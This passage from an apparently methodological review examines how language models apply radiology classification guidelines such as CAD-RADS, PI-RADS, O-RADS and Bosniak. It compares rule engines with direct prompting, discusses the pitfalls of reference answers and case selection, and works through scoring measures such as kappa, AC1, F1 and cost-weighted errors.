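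Eight models classified each mass in three ways: without the rules, with the full rules in the prompt, and by extracting 17 features that a Python program used to classify the mass. All three prompts included two examples.

| Model | No rules | Rules in prompt | Extraction and rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.6% | 82.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.5% | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.9% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
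| Grok 4.5 | 87.2% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 93.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 90.5% | 93.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

The rule engine improved every model's accuracy, and the weakest models gained the most. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made 16 errors with the rules in its prompt and five with the rule engine. These models date from 2026, so the advantage isn't limited to obsolete systems.

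However, the rule engine may not account for all of the improvement. Filling in 17 features could make a model read more carefully, and Tan and colleagues refined the extraction prompt on a separate set of reports. A fairer test of the rule engine would give the model the same completed list of features and ask it to apply the rules itself.

Lu and colleagues ran a test like this on lung cancer cases. A model and a rule engine received the same facts and chose which treatment scenario in the guidelines applied. The rule engine matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 59.5% with its best prompt, which included the guideline's rules. A prompt asking it to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples to that prompt lowered agreement to 35.4%.

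When the researchers grouped similar scenarios, step-by-step reasoning matched the rule engine at 94.2%. The model's errors were usually in choosing the wrong branch within the right part of the guideline, like choosing 4A instead of 4B. The study used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gap would probably be much smaller for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol.

An earlier study of ovarian MRI reports also found higher accuracy when extraction was separated from rule application. According to *Hybrid AI Enhances O-RADS MRI Scoring*, a summary on the trade site HealthManagement, Bhayana and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was 90% accurate with the rules in its prompt and 97% accurate when it extracted features for a fixed formula. On reports written before the hospital adopted the scoring system, accuracy was 87% and 95%, respectively. Those reports are a useful check because radiologists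 had not yet learned to use the guideline's vocabulary.

### Extraction errors carry through

A rule engine can't correct a fact that was extracted incorrectly. All three of Gemini 3.6 Flash's remaining errors in the ovarian ultrasound study came from extraction. The model invented features of a normal cyst in one case, missed an irregular shape in another, and missed fluid in the abdomen in the third. Missing the fluid moved a mass from category 5, the highest risk, to category 3.

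In the lung cancer study, the rule engine chose the right scenario in 67.0% of cases when it received the facts in structured fields. The same rules were right in only 24.7% of cases when the engine worked from a free-text patient summary and the model's own guess at the cancer stage.

Many extraction errors don't affect the category. In the ultrasound study, Gemini 3.6 Flash was 98.9% accurate across 16 features. If its errors had been independent, it would have recorded every feature correctly for only about 84% of masses, yet 99.2% of the categories were right. More than half of its errors were on a single feature, whether a cyst had only one chamber, and these seldom changed the category. Average accuracy across features is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the categories, and developers need to know which errors change the category.

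Extraction is also accurate for pancreatic cysts. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) describes a system that extracts features from reports and maps them to guideline risk categories. GPT-4o and smaller models trained for the task extracted 97% to 98% of the features correctly.

### GPT-4o and a rule engine on coronary reports

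In *Leveraging GPT-4o for Automated Extraction and Categorization of CAD-RADS Features* (2025), Chen, Dong and colleagues applied the two-stage design to 999 real coronary CT reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. GPT-4o recorded the narrowing, plaque and stents in each of 18 artery segments. A Python program then computed the CAD-RADS category and plaque code.

The CAD-RADS category was correct for 977 reports (97.8%) and the plaque code for 964 (96.5%). Chen and colleagues traced 20 of the 22 category errors to extraction and the other two to incomplete output from the model, and none of the errors came from the rules. In one extraction error, GPT-4o recorded 10–20% narrowing in a patient whose arteries were clear, which raised the category from 0 to 1.

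Six of the plaque errors came from the wording of the reports. Some radiologists described a middle segment of the circumflex artery, but the 18-segment scheme divides that artery into only two parts. GPT-4o sometimes counted one diseased segment as two, and the program then returned a higher plaque code. A programmer can write a rule for this only after someone notices how the local radiologists use the term.

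The system correctly classified all 39 category 4B reports and all eight category 5 reports. In the study by Rong and colleagues, GPT-4o alone got only about a third of the severe cases right. A rule engine should help with these categories, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the Guangzhou reports were in the original Chinese and included the impression, and Chen and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o without the program.

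The selection of reports is a bigger limitation. The researchers started with 12,722 reports and removed 8,465 that described no significant abnormality. They then removed 3,258 because the findings were incomplete or didn't clearly describe the major arteries, which left fewer than a quarter of the abnormal reports. The 97.8% therefore applies to reports that already contained the facts the program needed.

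### Non-diagnostic scans in the Tampa reports

None of the Guangzhou reports was in category N, so the study doesn't cover non-diagnostic scans. The best evidence on this category comes from Balaji and colleagues, whose 940 reports from Tampa General Hospital form the public dataset CCTA-RADS.

Their system also has two stages, but it uses a trained classifier instead of a rule engine. GPT-4o-mini reorganizes each report into fixed fields, and then BioBERT, a small model trained on biomedical text, assigns the category. BioBERT learned the categories from labelled reports, so it can repeat patterns in those labels but has no explicit rule that a cardiologist could check.

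This system reached 92% accuracy and an F1 score of 90%. GPT-4o and o3, which classified the reports directly, had accuracies of 84% to 86% and F1 scores of 81% to 84%. On category N, BioBERT was right 68% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the direct models.

These figures come from different sets of reports. The two-stage system was tested on 141 held-out reports, 15% of the dataset. GPT-4o's reported accuracy of 76.47% on category 5 corresponds to 13 of 17 reports, but the whole dataset contains only seven category 5 reports. The direct models' results across all categories fit a total of about 1,090 reports, more than the published dataset holds, so these models may have been tested on an earlier, larger version. Part of the two-stage system's lead could therefore come from differences between the test sets.

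The system's perfect scores on categories 3 and 4 are also weak evidence of its accuracy, because the published percentages imply that the test set had only about 19 reports in these two categories combined. Getting 19 out of 19 right is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%. The test set seems to have contained just one category 5 report (total blockage), which BioBERT placed in category 1 (minimal narrowing).

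For category N, 68% is 15 of 22 reports. Six of the seven misclassified reports were placed in categories 0, 1 or 2, for which the guideline suggests no further test. Those patients would be told that their arteries were fine even though part of the scan was unreadable.

Category N is probably difficult for models because the important information is about the scan rather than the arteries. A report may mention motion in a section on image quality and then describe each vessel as if nothing were wrong. When Balaji and colleagues hid one section at a time, hiding the section on technical quality had by far the largest effect on BioBERT's correct N answers. This suggests that a separate field for image quality helps, though a rule engine could use the field only if it listed the affected segments.

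Some wording would still require judgment. One Tampa report describes a circumflex artery as "poorly opacified, but appears grossly patent", meaning little dye reached it but it looked open. The reference category was 1, although a more cautious reader might have called the segment unreadable.

Bad reference labels may also partly explain the direct models' low scores. The extraction prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to enter "N" if a report didn't state a CAD-RADS category, but "N" also marks unreadable scans. Balaji and colleagues say that specialists assigned categories to reports without one, which should have prevented confusion between the two. If some of the automatic entries still reached the reference labels, some reports would be labeled "N" only because they lacked a category.

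### When a report is silent

If a report doesn't mention the circumflex artery, a program can treat the artery as normal, assign no category, or assign one with a warning. Treating it as normal produces the most categories and the most dangerous errors. Assigning no category is safer, but at the Guangzhou hospital it could have meant sending most of the abnormal reports to a radiologist. The ovarian ultrasound study also excluded reports that lacked key features, so neither study measured how well a rule engine handles missing facts.

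A warning is the best choice if someone will read it. It also lets the software distinguish gaps that could change the category from those that can't. A missing circumflex finding can't change the category from 5 if another artery is totally blocked, but it could change the category from 0 to any other if the remaining arteries are clear.

An empty field can mean that the radiologist never mentioned a finding or that the model overlooked it, and the table may not show which. In the Munich study, incomplete transcription was the main problem in 63 of the 100 reports with the lowest similarity scores, while invented content was the main problem in only four. Puttkammer and colleagues consider omissions easier to handle than inventions because an empty field is visible. That helps a person who can go back to the report, but the rule engine receives only the table. Asking a second model to search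 the report for each missing fact would be a sensible precaution.

Invented content is rarer and harder to spot. Residents found unsupported content in 11 of the 920 reports, all among the 30% in which the model's output was least similar to the corrected version. Puttkammer and colleagues suggest comparing the output with the original report in the same way to choose which reports a person should check.

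### Keeping the rules up to date

A rule engine has to be updated when a guideline changes. When PI-RADS moved from version 2 to 2.1, for example, a program would have needed new code to upgrade some transition-zone lesions. But the guideline version is explicit, and a hospital can reclassify its old cases without running the language model again, provided the stored facts are detailed enough. A table that recorded "multiple septa" for the 2005 Bosniak rules would be of little use for the 2019 rules, which require a count.

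Mistakes in the code can be serious because they affect every patient to whom the faulty rule applies. If a rule engine had contained the Bonn prompt's error about irregular thickening, it would have misclassified the same kind of cyst every time. But a programmer can test the code on cases just above and below each threshold before anyone uses it.

Language models can help write the rules. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft theirs, then checked the code by hand and tested it on examples from the guidelines. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) describes a similar process, also with human review of the rules, for English guidelines on lung and pancreatic cancer. A radiologist and a programmer can review a few pages of code when a guideline changes, but nobody can check a model's reasoning on every report.

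## What counts as the correct reference answer

A system can read a report and apply the rule correctly but still be marked wrong, because its score also depends on the reference answers. Researchers take these answers from five sources: the category in the original report, a new expert reading of the text, a new reading of the images, the label that a synthetic report was written to match, or a later outcome such as a biopsy result. The correct answer for the same report can differ depending on which source they use.

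Here is an invented example.

> Left anterior descending artery: mixed plaque in the proximal segment with moderate to severe narrowing. No plaque or narrowing in the other arteries.

Suppose a radiologist judges a narrowing to be about 70% and writes CAD-RADS 4A in the impression. Two experts who read only the findings section can't choose between 3 and 4A. A colleague who rereads the images measures 65%, which is category 3. During catheter angiography, a cardiologist measures 45%, which would be category 2. If a researcher had invented the report to illustrate category 3, its label would be 3. A model that answers "3" matches the colleague and the researcher but not the original radiologist or the cardiologist.

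| Source of the reference answer | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Does the model agree with the radiologist who saw the scan? | The radiologist may have used details that the text omits |
| Expert reading of the text | Does the model classify the description as an expert would? | If there is only one expert, that person's mistakes count against the model |
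| New reading of the images | Does the model's category fit the scan? | The model loses marks for the original radiologist's mistakes and omissions |
| Label of a synthetic report | Can the model recover the category the writer intended? | The text may be unusually clear, or may not fit its label |
| Later outcome | Did the category predict the patient's disease? | A correct category can precede either result, and only some patients have the test |

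An expert's reading of the report text is the best reference answer for applying a guideline to a report, because the expert and the model have the same information.

### Original categories and leaked answers

The category the radiologist originally assigned is easy to collect, and it is the right reference for a tool meant to reproduce what the referring doctor received. But a radiologist who writes "small enhancing nodule" and assigns Bosniak IV may have seen sharp margins on the images without mentioning them. A model that answers "III or IV" would then be marked wrong even though it read the text correctly.

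In the PI-RADS study by Lee and colleagues, the senior radiologist's five disagreements with the original categories all counted as the radiologist's errors. Some could have come from mistakes in the original reports or from details the text omitted, but the comparison can't show which.

Silbergleit and colleagues had the senior author confirm each original CAD-RADS category. This should catch obvious mistakes, but people who see a proposed answer first are more likely to accept it, so the check isn't an independent second reading.

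Researchers also have to hide the original category from the model. Silbergleit and colleagues removed the impression for this reason, but the findings section might still state the category, as in "Bosniak IIF cyst, unchanged since last year". Advice such as "repeat CT in 6 months" also partly reveals it, since only one Bosniak class normally leads to that advice.

If the report's only measurement is in the impression, deleting the impression leaves a question that nobody could answer, yet the original category still counts as correct. Someone has to check that the edited report still supports an answer.

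### One expert's mistakes

In the study by Lorusso and colleagues, the junior radiologist disagreed with the senior radiologist's reference category on 19 of the 196 reports. A model that gave the same category as the junior radiologist every time would have been marked wrong on those 19 reports, almost 10% of the total, including any where the junior radiologist was right.

The problem is clearer with the modifiers. The senior radiologist added the E modifier, for narrowing not caused by plaque, to five reports, and the junior added it to 11. Judging from the published agreement, the junior's 11 included all five of the senior's. If the other six were also correct, the reference missed more than half of the reports that needed the modifier. The two radiologists still agreed on 96.9% of reports, because neither added the modifier to most of them.

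The choice of human reader as the reference can matter more than the choice of model. In the PI-RADS study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o matched the expert on 56% of reports and the less experienced fellow on 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 59% and 45%. Changing the human reader moved each model's score by 12 to 14 points, while the two models were never more than three points apart. The expert was a reasonable reference, but no one can tell from the 56% alone how much the score depends on that choice.

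### How much radiologists disagree about the images

Going back to the images might seem like the way to settle the correct category, but radiologists often disagree about the same scan.

*Inter-reader agreement of the prostate imaging reporting and data system version v2.1* (Wen, Ji and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review, pooled 12 studies with 2,475 patients in total and found a kappa of 0.65 for PI-RADS version 2.1. Kappa in individual studies ranged from 0.42 to 0.89. Agreement was higher at the threshold of category 4 or above (0.70) than at category 3 or above (0.58). One aim of version 2.1 was to make radiologists agree more often in the transition zone, but in six studies directly comparing the versions, kappa was 0.61 with version 2.1 and 0.59 with the previous version.

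Agreement between readers varies just as much in studies outside that review. In *Characterization of high-grade prostate cancer at multiparametric MRI*, which had 21 readers, kappa was 0.43 to 0.47 among senior radiologists and 0.39 among junior radiologists. In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1* (2026), kappa among the three radiologists was 0.75.

For the 2019 Bosniak classification, Zhang and colleagues list kappas of 0.44 to 0.80 on CT and 0.39 to 0.76 on MRI. The lowest values came from a Canadian study whose three readers had only one or two years' experience. But another Canadian study with equally junior readers reported 0.80, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Most of the studies found no substantial improvement in agreement over the 2005 version, despite the 2019 version's numerical definitions.

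How often radiologists agree when applying CAD-RADS varies a lot between studies. In *CAD-RADS 2.0: Comparison of methods for assessment of plaque burden* (2026), two radiologists independently chose the same category for 91 of 132 patients (68.9%). In *Interobserver Reliability of the Coronary Artery Disease Reporting and Data System*, pairs of radiologists agreed 84.7% of the time on average. In that study, agreement was lower for patients with modifiers (62%) than for those without (81%).

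Category 3 seems to be the hardest. It had the lowest kappa of any category in *Inter-observer agreement and image quality of model-based algorithm*, though still a high one at 0.80. *The validity and applicability of CAD-RADS in the management of patients* reports an intraclass correlation (another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.47 for category 3 and 0.99 for all categories together. Agreement can therefore be poor at the category where doctors start to consider further tests, even when the overall figure is excellent.

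Agreement is usually higher when the radiologists read only text.

| Guideline | Agreement from images | Agreement from text |
|---|---|---|
| PI-RADS | Pooled kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.93 with the original category on structured reports; 0.50 to 0.68 between readers of free text, on a similar scale |
| Bosniak (2019) | Kappa 0.39 to 0.80 | No comparable figure |
| CAD-RADS | Same category for 69% to 85% | Same category for 90% to 99% |

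The person who wrote a report has already decided what the scan shows, so a model applying CAD-RADS to the text has an easier task than radiologists reading the scan. It would therefore be misleading to excuse a model's 80% score on report text by pointing out that two radiologists agreed on only 69% of scans.

Free-text PI-RADS reports are the exception. The human readers in the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues agreed with each other about as often as radiologists typically do when reading images, although the statistics differ slightly. These reports leave so much to interpretation that no model could match every reader.

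### Excluding ambiguous reports

Researchers can raise every score by dropping reports that are hard to classify. Suppose a sample has 80 clear reports and 20 ambiguous ones, and a model is right on 95% of the clear reports and half of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 86% on the whole sample and 95% on the clear reports alone. Agreement between the human readers rises for the same reason.

Wen and colleagues excluded 152 of 391 prostate reports because the patient had no targeted biopsy, the report didn't describe the contrast images, or the images were blurred or contained artifacts. Apart from the biopsy requirement, these criteria removed reports in which a model would have had to notice that information was missing.

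Rong and colleagues may have selected their CAD-RADS reports further after excluding the incomplete ones. They sorted the remaining reports into provisional categories, radiologists then graded them independently, and the final sample had exactly 300 reports in each of seven categories. Either the provisional sorting was almost perfect, which would suggest that the reports were very clear, or the researchers replaced some reports after grading. Either would help explain why the radiologists agreed almost perfectly.

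Excluding reports is reasonable if the researchers publish how many they excluded and why. The result then applies to reports like those that remained, and a hospital can estimate how many of its own would qualify.

### Labels for synthetic reports

To make a synthetic report, a researcher chooses the category and then writes a description to fit it. This is the easiest way to test rare categories, and it doesn't put any patient's privacy at risk. But the label reflects what the writer intended, which may differ from what the text supports. A writer who plans a Bosniak IIF cyst with four septa might write "several thin septa", and a model would be marked wrong for correctly pointing out that the number is missing.

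An independent reader who doesn't know the intended label can catch this mistake, but a reviewer asked only to confirm the label may miss it. Bose and colleagues had two radiologists check each of their synthetic reports. This is better than relying on the model that wrote them, though independent classification would have been a stronger test.

Synthetic reports can also be clearer than real ones. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by having radiologists with more than ten years' experience base the wording on real cases.

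### Biopsies, surgery and angiography

A later outcome, such as a biopsy result, shows whether a patient had disease, not whether the guideline was applied correctly. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, the expert placed 48 men in category 4, and biopsies found important cancer in only 21 of them. Using the biopsy result as the reference would make more than half of the expert's category 4 answers errors, even though a category estimates the likelihood of cancer and can be correct for a man who doesn't have it.

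Researchers can use outcomes to check whether a category carries the expected risk across many patients, but they have to consider which patients were tested. More than half of the eight Bosniak studies in the review by Zhang and colleagues included only masses that a pathologist had examined. These samples contained too many suspicious masses because they left out patients whose doctors chose to monitor a harmless-looking cyst. Two studies also accepted at least five years of follow-up when there was no pathology result, which let them include some of these patients.

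The angiography results in Rong and colleagues' study have the same selection problem.

### Following the guideline and doing what is best

A model can follow a guideline perfectly and still give a patient poor advice if the guideline is wrong or doesn't suit that patient. Fleischner is a useful test case because it has a numerical aim, which is to recommend further scans when the chance of lung cancer is at least 1% and avoid them when it is lower.

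Farjah, Monsell and colleagues (2022) checked whether the advice meets this aim in *Fleischner Society Guideline Recommendations for Incidentally Detected Pulmonary Nodules*. They studied 5,444 people from two health systems whose CT scans between 2005 and 2015 had shown solid nodules by chance. They divided the patients into 12 groups by smoking status and the size and number of nodules. Using cancer registries, they found that 214 patients (3.9%) were diagnosed with lung cancer within two years.

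In seven groups, the cancer risk was clearly on the side of the 1% threshold that the advice implied. These groups included 51% of the patients and 91% of the cancers. In the other five, the confidence interval for the risk included 1%, so the data couldn't show whether the advice met the aim.

The five uncertain groups contained 2,679 people and 20 cancers, an overall risk of about 0.75%. Even with all five combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.2%. The risk is so close to the threshold that only a much larger study could show whether it is above or below.

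Farjah and colleagues compared the Fleischner guideline's advice with the risk of cancer, but they didn't test whether people who followed it lived longer or avoided unnecessary procedures. They also used smoking as the only personal risk factor to form the groups, although the guideline considers several others. Yee therefore goes further than the evidence in *How good is Fleischner criteria for incidental lung nodules?* by reporting that the results appear to suggest the guidelines are effective.

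The 1% threshold won't suit every patient either. Consider an 88-year-old man with a 7 mm nodule and severe heart failure, who couldn't tolerate treatment for lung cancer. Fleischner recommends a CT at 6 to 12 months, but his doctor might sensibly advise against any more scans. The CT is the correct answer if the study tests whether a model follows Fleischner. If the study tests whether a model gives the best advice, the prompt needs to mention his heart failure, and the judges need a basis other than the guideline for choosing the reference answer. A study that asks models to follow the guideline but scores them on the best advice, or the reverse, will penalize them for following instructions.

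### When two answers are correct

Clear report text can still have two defensible answers, most obviously when a guideline has more than one version. Wu and colleagues fixed their versions in advance, which was good practice, but they tested chatbots whose training data ended in September 2021 on lung and ovarian guidelines from 2022. A chatbot that correctly applied the older lung guideline would be no use to a hospital using the 2022 version, but its wrong answers wouldn't show that it couldn't apply rules.

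Local conventions can have the same effect. The Italian hospital's report template defined moderate narrowing as 50–70% and severe narrowing as 70–99%, so a narrowing of exactly 70% fits both descriptions. CAD-RADS 2.0 counts 70% as severe, so if a report says only "moderate", a reader who knows the template can't completely rule out category 4A.

The CAD-RADS plaque code also depends on how plaque is assessed. In the 2026 comparison of plaque methods, 34 of the 132 patients were in P3 by calcium score, 28 by the number of affected segments and 17 by eye, so the reference answer has to include the method.

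### A sound procedure

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by building the reference answers in this order:

1. Name the guideline and its version, and write down any local conventions, before anyone classifies a report.
2. Prepare the text for the model, remove leaked answers, and give the human readers exactly the same text.
3. Have at least two radiologists classify every report independently, without seeing the original category or any model's answer.
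4. Ask a third radiologist to resolve disagreements and record the reason for each decision.
5. Record every acceptable answer, and write "cannot be determined" when the text lacks a fact that the rule needs.
6. Publish how often the readers agreed before anyone resolved their differences, with figures for each category, and list the exclusions.

For the invented coronary report with "moderate to severe" narrowing, the record might look like this:

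| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideline | CAD-RADS 2.0, no local conventions |
| First reader | 3 |
| Second reader | 4A |
| Third reader's decision | Single category cannot be determined; 3 and 4A both possible |
| Missing fact | Percentage narrowing |

Making a third reader choose one category would hide the ambiguity, and the model would have about an even chance of being marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Discussion between readers can also hide disagreement. Akdal Dolek and Besler used a consensus of two radiologists, which is better than relying on one, but a consensus is most informative when the researchers also publish each reader's initial choice.

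Researchers will still find mistakes in the reference answers after they run the models, as Park and colleagues did when they reviewed outputs that had counted as errors. If researchers review only the reports on which the model and the reference disagree, their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it, because mistakes that the model shares with the reference go unnoticed. Reviewing a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common those shared mistakes are.

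A model's score is easier to interpret alongside the scores of human readers on the same cases. *Automating the Management of Extraspinal Findings in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Spine Studies* (2026) tested a model on C-RADS, a system for classifying incidental findings. The model matched the reference in 96.8% of cases, and two human readers matched it in 95.5% and 94.8%. Since the trained readers did no better, the model's 3.2% disagreement with the reference is not necessarily a shortcoming specific to the model.

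## How to score categories and recommendations

A model's score depends on how much each kind of mistake counts, even when every report has a sound reference answer. Two models that each make ten mistakes when sorting the same 100 reports into low, intermediate and high risk can therefore get different scores if they make different kinds of mistakes.

| Reference category | Reports | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
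|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 60 low | 50 low, 10 intermediate |
| Intermediate | 10 | 10 intermediate | 10 intermediate |
| High | 30 | 20 high, 10 intermediate | 30 high |

Both models are 90% accurate, but model A missed a third of the high-risk patients and model B missed none. Most of the usual measures give the two models nearly the same score.

### Accuracy and valid outputs

Three of the simplest measures are shares of all the reports in the test.

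```
exact-match accuracy = reports given the reference category / all reports
merged accuracy      = reports placed in the right group    / all reports
valid-output rate    = reports given a permitted category   / all reports
```

Exact-match accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a model made. Merged accuracy ignores mistakes within a group, such as 4A for 4B, so the choice of groups can change which model scores higher. For example, if model A's only mistake is to confuse intermediate with high in 10% of reports, and model B's is to confuse low with intermediate in 10%, then merging intermediate with high gives A 100% and B 90%, while merging low with intermediate reverses the scores. Researchers should therefore group categories by what the guideline recommends for each, and choose the groups before they see any results.

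The valid-output rate measures only how often a model gives a permitted answer, so a program that answers "low" every time scores 100%. Accuracy also depends on whether invalid answers are counted. If a model gives 80 valid answers to 100 reports and 72 of them are correct, its accuracy is 72% on all the reports and 90% on the valid answers. The 90% figure is useful to a hospital that sends every report with an invalid answer to a radiologist, but only if the hospital also knows that this would be 20% of reports.

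### Recall and macro F1

Recall is the share of a category's reports that the model correctly places in that category. For each category, TP (true positives) is the number of reports the model correctly placed there, FP (false positives) the number it wrongly placed there, and FN (false negatives) the number it wrongly left out.

```
recall   = TP / (TP + FN)
F1       = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)
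macro F1 = average of the F1 scores for all categories
```

Model A's recall for high-risk reports is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and model B's is 100%. This measure doesn't count false alarms, so a program that answered "high" for every report would also score 100%. Papers therefore have to report recall for every category, which here would show that model B found only 83% of the low-risk reports.

F1 counts both missed reports and false alarms. Macro F1 is 0.82 for model A and 0.86 for model B. Model B is safer, but it scores higher only because its ten mistakes are a smaller share of the 60 low-risk reports than model A's ten are of the 30 high-risk reports. If there were 30 low-risk and 60 high-risk reports, the same mistakes would put model A ahead.

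Macro F1 also weights rare and common categories equally. This stops common categories from dominating the score but makes the score unstable. If a CAD-RADS test has seven categories and only one report in category 5, missing that report lowers macro F1 by at least 0.14.

### Agreement corrected for chance

A program that always answered "low" would be right on 60 of the 100 reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement (the exact-match accuracy) with the agreement expected by chance.

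```
kappa           = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)
expected        = sum over categories of
                  (share in reference answers × share in model's answers)
```

For model A, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.82. Model B's kappa is 0.83, and the kappa of the program that always answers "low" is 0.

Kappa can reveal a model's bias towards common scores when accuracy does not. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade clinical answers the way doctors do. When they skipped a step that balanced the training examples, the model drifted towards giving the most common scores. Its accuracy on one task stayed about the same, but its weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

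Weighted kappa takes into account how far apart the two answers are.

```
weighted kappa = 1 - (average observed distance / average expected distance)
```

The linear version measures distance as the number of steps between two categories, and the quadratic version squares that number. Each model in the example made ten one-step mistakes, so the average observed distance is 0.10. The average expected distance on the linear scale is 0.86 for model A and 0.92 for model B, which gives weighted kappas of 0.88 and 0.89.

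These values are higher than plain kappa because all the mistakes were near misses. But the steps between categories aren't equally important. Moving a patient from CAD-RADS 2 to 1 doesn't change further testing, while moving one from 3 to 2 can cancel a test the patient needs. Category N has no natural place in the order. Both forms of kappa also count upgrades and downgrades equally.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently.

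```
AC1      = (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)
expected = sum over categories of m × (1 - m) / (number of categories - 1)
m        = average of the category's share in the reference and model answers
```

Statisticians use AC1 because kappa can be low when nearly all cases belong to one category, even if two readers rarely disagree. Suppose two readers both call 92 of 100 reports low-risk, both call two high-risk, and disagree on the other six, each calling three of them high-risk. They agree on 94% of reports, but kappa is only 0.37, while AC1 is 0.93. AC1 may more fairly describe how often they agree. But if one reader is the reference and the other is a model, the model found only two of the five high-risk reports.

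AC1 can also flatter a useless program. In the 100-report example, always answering "low" earns an AC1 of 0.52.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Recall, low risk | 100% | 83% |
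| Recall, high risk | 67% | 100% |

The difference is obvious only in the recall for each category. If a study also publishes the full table of reference categories against model answers, readers can calculate any of these measures themselves.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Researchers can penalize each kind of mistake according to its consequences. Here, the penalty is 5 points for a missed high-risk case and 1 point for a false alarm.

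| Mistake | Cost each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk case placed lower | 5 | 10 cases, 50 points | None |
| Low-risk case placed higher | 1 | None | 10 cases, 10 points |
| Total | | 50 points | 10 points |

The number 5 is a value judgement. No experiment can establish how many needless biopsies are as bad as one delayed cancer diagnosis, and patients will disagree about it. Scoring by accuracy also involves a value judgement, because it treats every mistake as equally bad, which few doctors would defend for a missed cancer.

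The exact penalty for a missed case often doesn't matter. Model B ranks above model A whenever a missed case is penalized more than a false alarm. The exact penalty does matter when model B is compared with a hypothetical model C that misses four high-risk cases and makes no other mistakes, so it is 96% accurate. At 5 points per missed case, model C gets 20 penalty points and ranks below model B. At 2 points, it gets 8 and ranks above model B. The two tie at 2.5 points, and publishing that break-even point would let each hospital decide whether its own penalty should be higher or lower.

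Counting changes in management is a simpler alternative that needs no numerical penalties for errors. *BI-RADS Category Assignments by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google Bard* (Cozzi et al., 2024) was an early example, using 2,400 breast-imaging reports in Italian, English and Dutch. Radiologists and three models assigned categories from the findings alone. The researchers then counted how often the new category would have moved a woman to a different management group (BI-RADS 0, 1–2, 3 or 4–5) and how often that change would have made her care worse.

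| Reader | AC1 with original category | Changed management | Worse management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing radiologists | 0.91 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 23.9% | 14.3% |
| Bard | 0.42 | 25.5% | 18.1% |

The models' disagreements were more frequent than the radiologists' and more often harmful. About 31% of the radiologists' changes in management would have harmed the patient's care, compared with 59% of GPT-4's and 71% of Bard's. AC1 does not measure this harm, and it was almost equal for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even though GPT-4 made 89 fewer harmful changes. These models are obsolete, but the method suits any guideline whose categories lead to different care. Rong and colleagues use the same idea in their four CAD-RADS treatment groups.

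### The effect of case mix

A model's overall accuracy depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of low-risk reports and 60% of high-risk ones. In a category-balanced sample, half the reports are high-risk, and the model's accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. If 10% of a hospital's reports are high-risk, the model's accuracy there is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

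The second figure sounds much better, but the model still misses 40% of high-risk patients, and a program that always answered "low" would be 90% accurate at this hospital. The model's high-risk labels are also less reliable there: 57% are correct, compared with 92% in the balanced sample. This is because a larger share of patients at the hospital are low-risk, which leaves more room for false alarms.

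Of the chance-corrected measures, kappa hardly changes between the balanced sample (0.55) and the hospital (0.54), while AC1 rises from 0.56 to 0.90. Anyone comparing AC1 values from two studies therefore needs to know the case mix in each.

A hospital can estimate a model's accuracy on its own reports by multiplying the published recall for each category by that category's share of the hospital's reports and adding the results. The estimate assumes that the hospital's reports are about as hard as the study's within each category.

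### Marking a recommendation in parts

A recommendation usually includes a test, a time and some conditions, so a single mark of right or wrong discards most of the information. In Kaya and colleagues' study of follow-up advice, the judges marked completeness and the type of scan separately from the timing, and accepted any type of scan that the guideline supported. The board-certified radiologist had the highest number of exactly correct timings but left out at least one finding that needed follow-up in 20 of 100 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable scan in ten cases and the radiologist in five.

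The judges also gave each recommendation an overall grade from 1 to 5. The median grade was 4 for GPT-4o, the radiologist and the resident, even though the resident made far more potentially harmful timing errors than GPT-4o. A median can stay the same even when the worst answers get much worse.

Partial credit needs written examples, or each judge will award it differently. *When AI joins the table*, a study of treatment advice for soft tissue sarcoma (a type of cancer), gave 0 to 2 points for each part of the advice. For diagnostic tests, a chest X-ray instead of a chest CT to look for spread earned 0, CT of the chest and abdomen without the pelvis earned 1, and a complete set of scans earned 2. An answer that added unnecessary tests without a reason could earn at most 1 point, which stops a model from scoring well by recommending every test.

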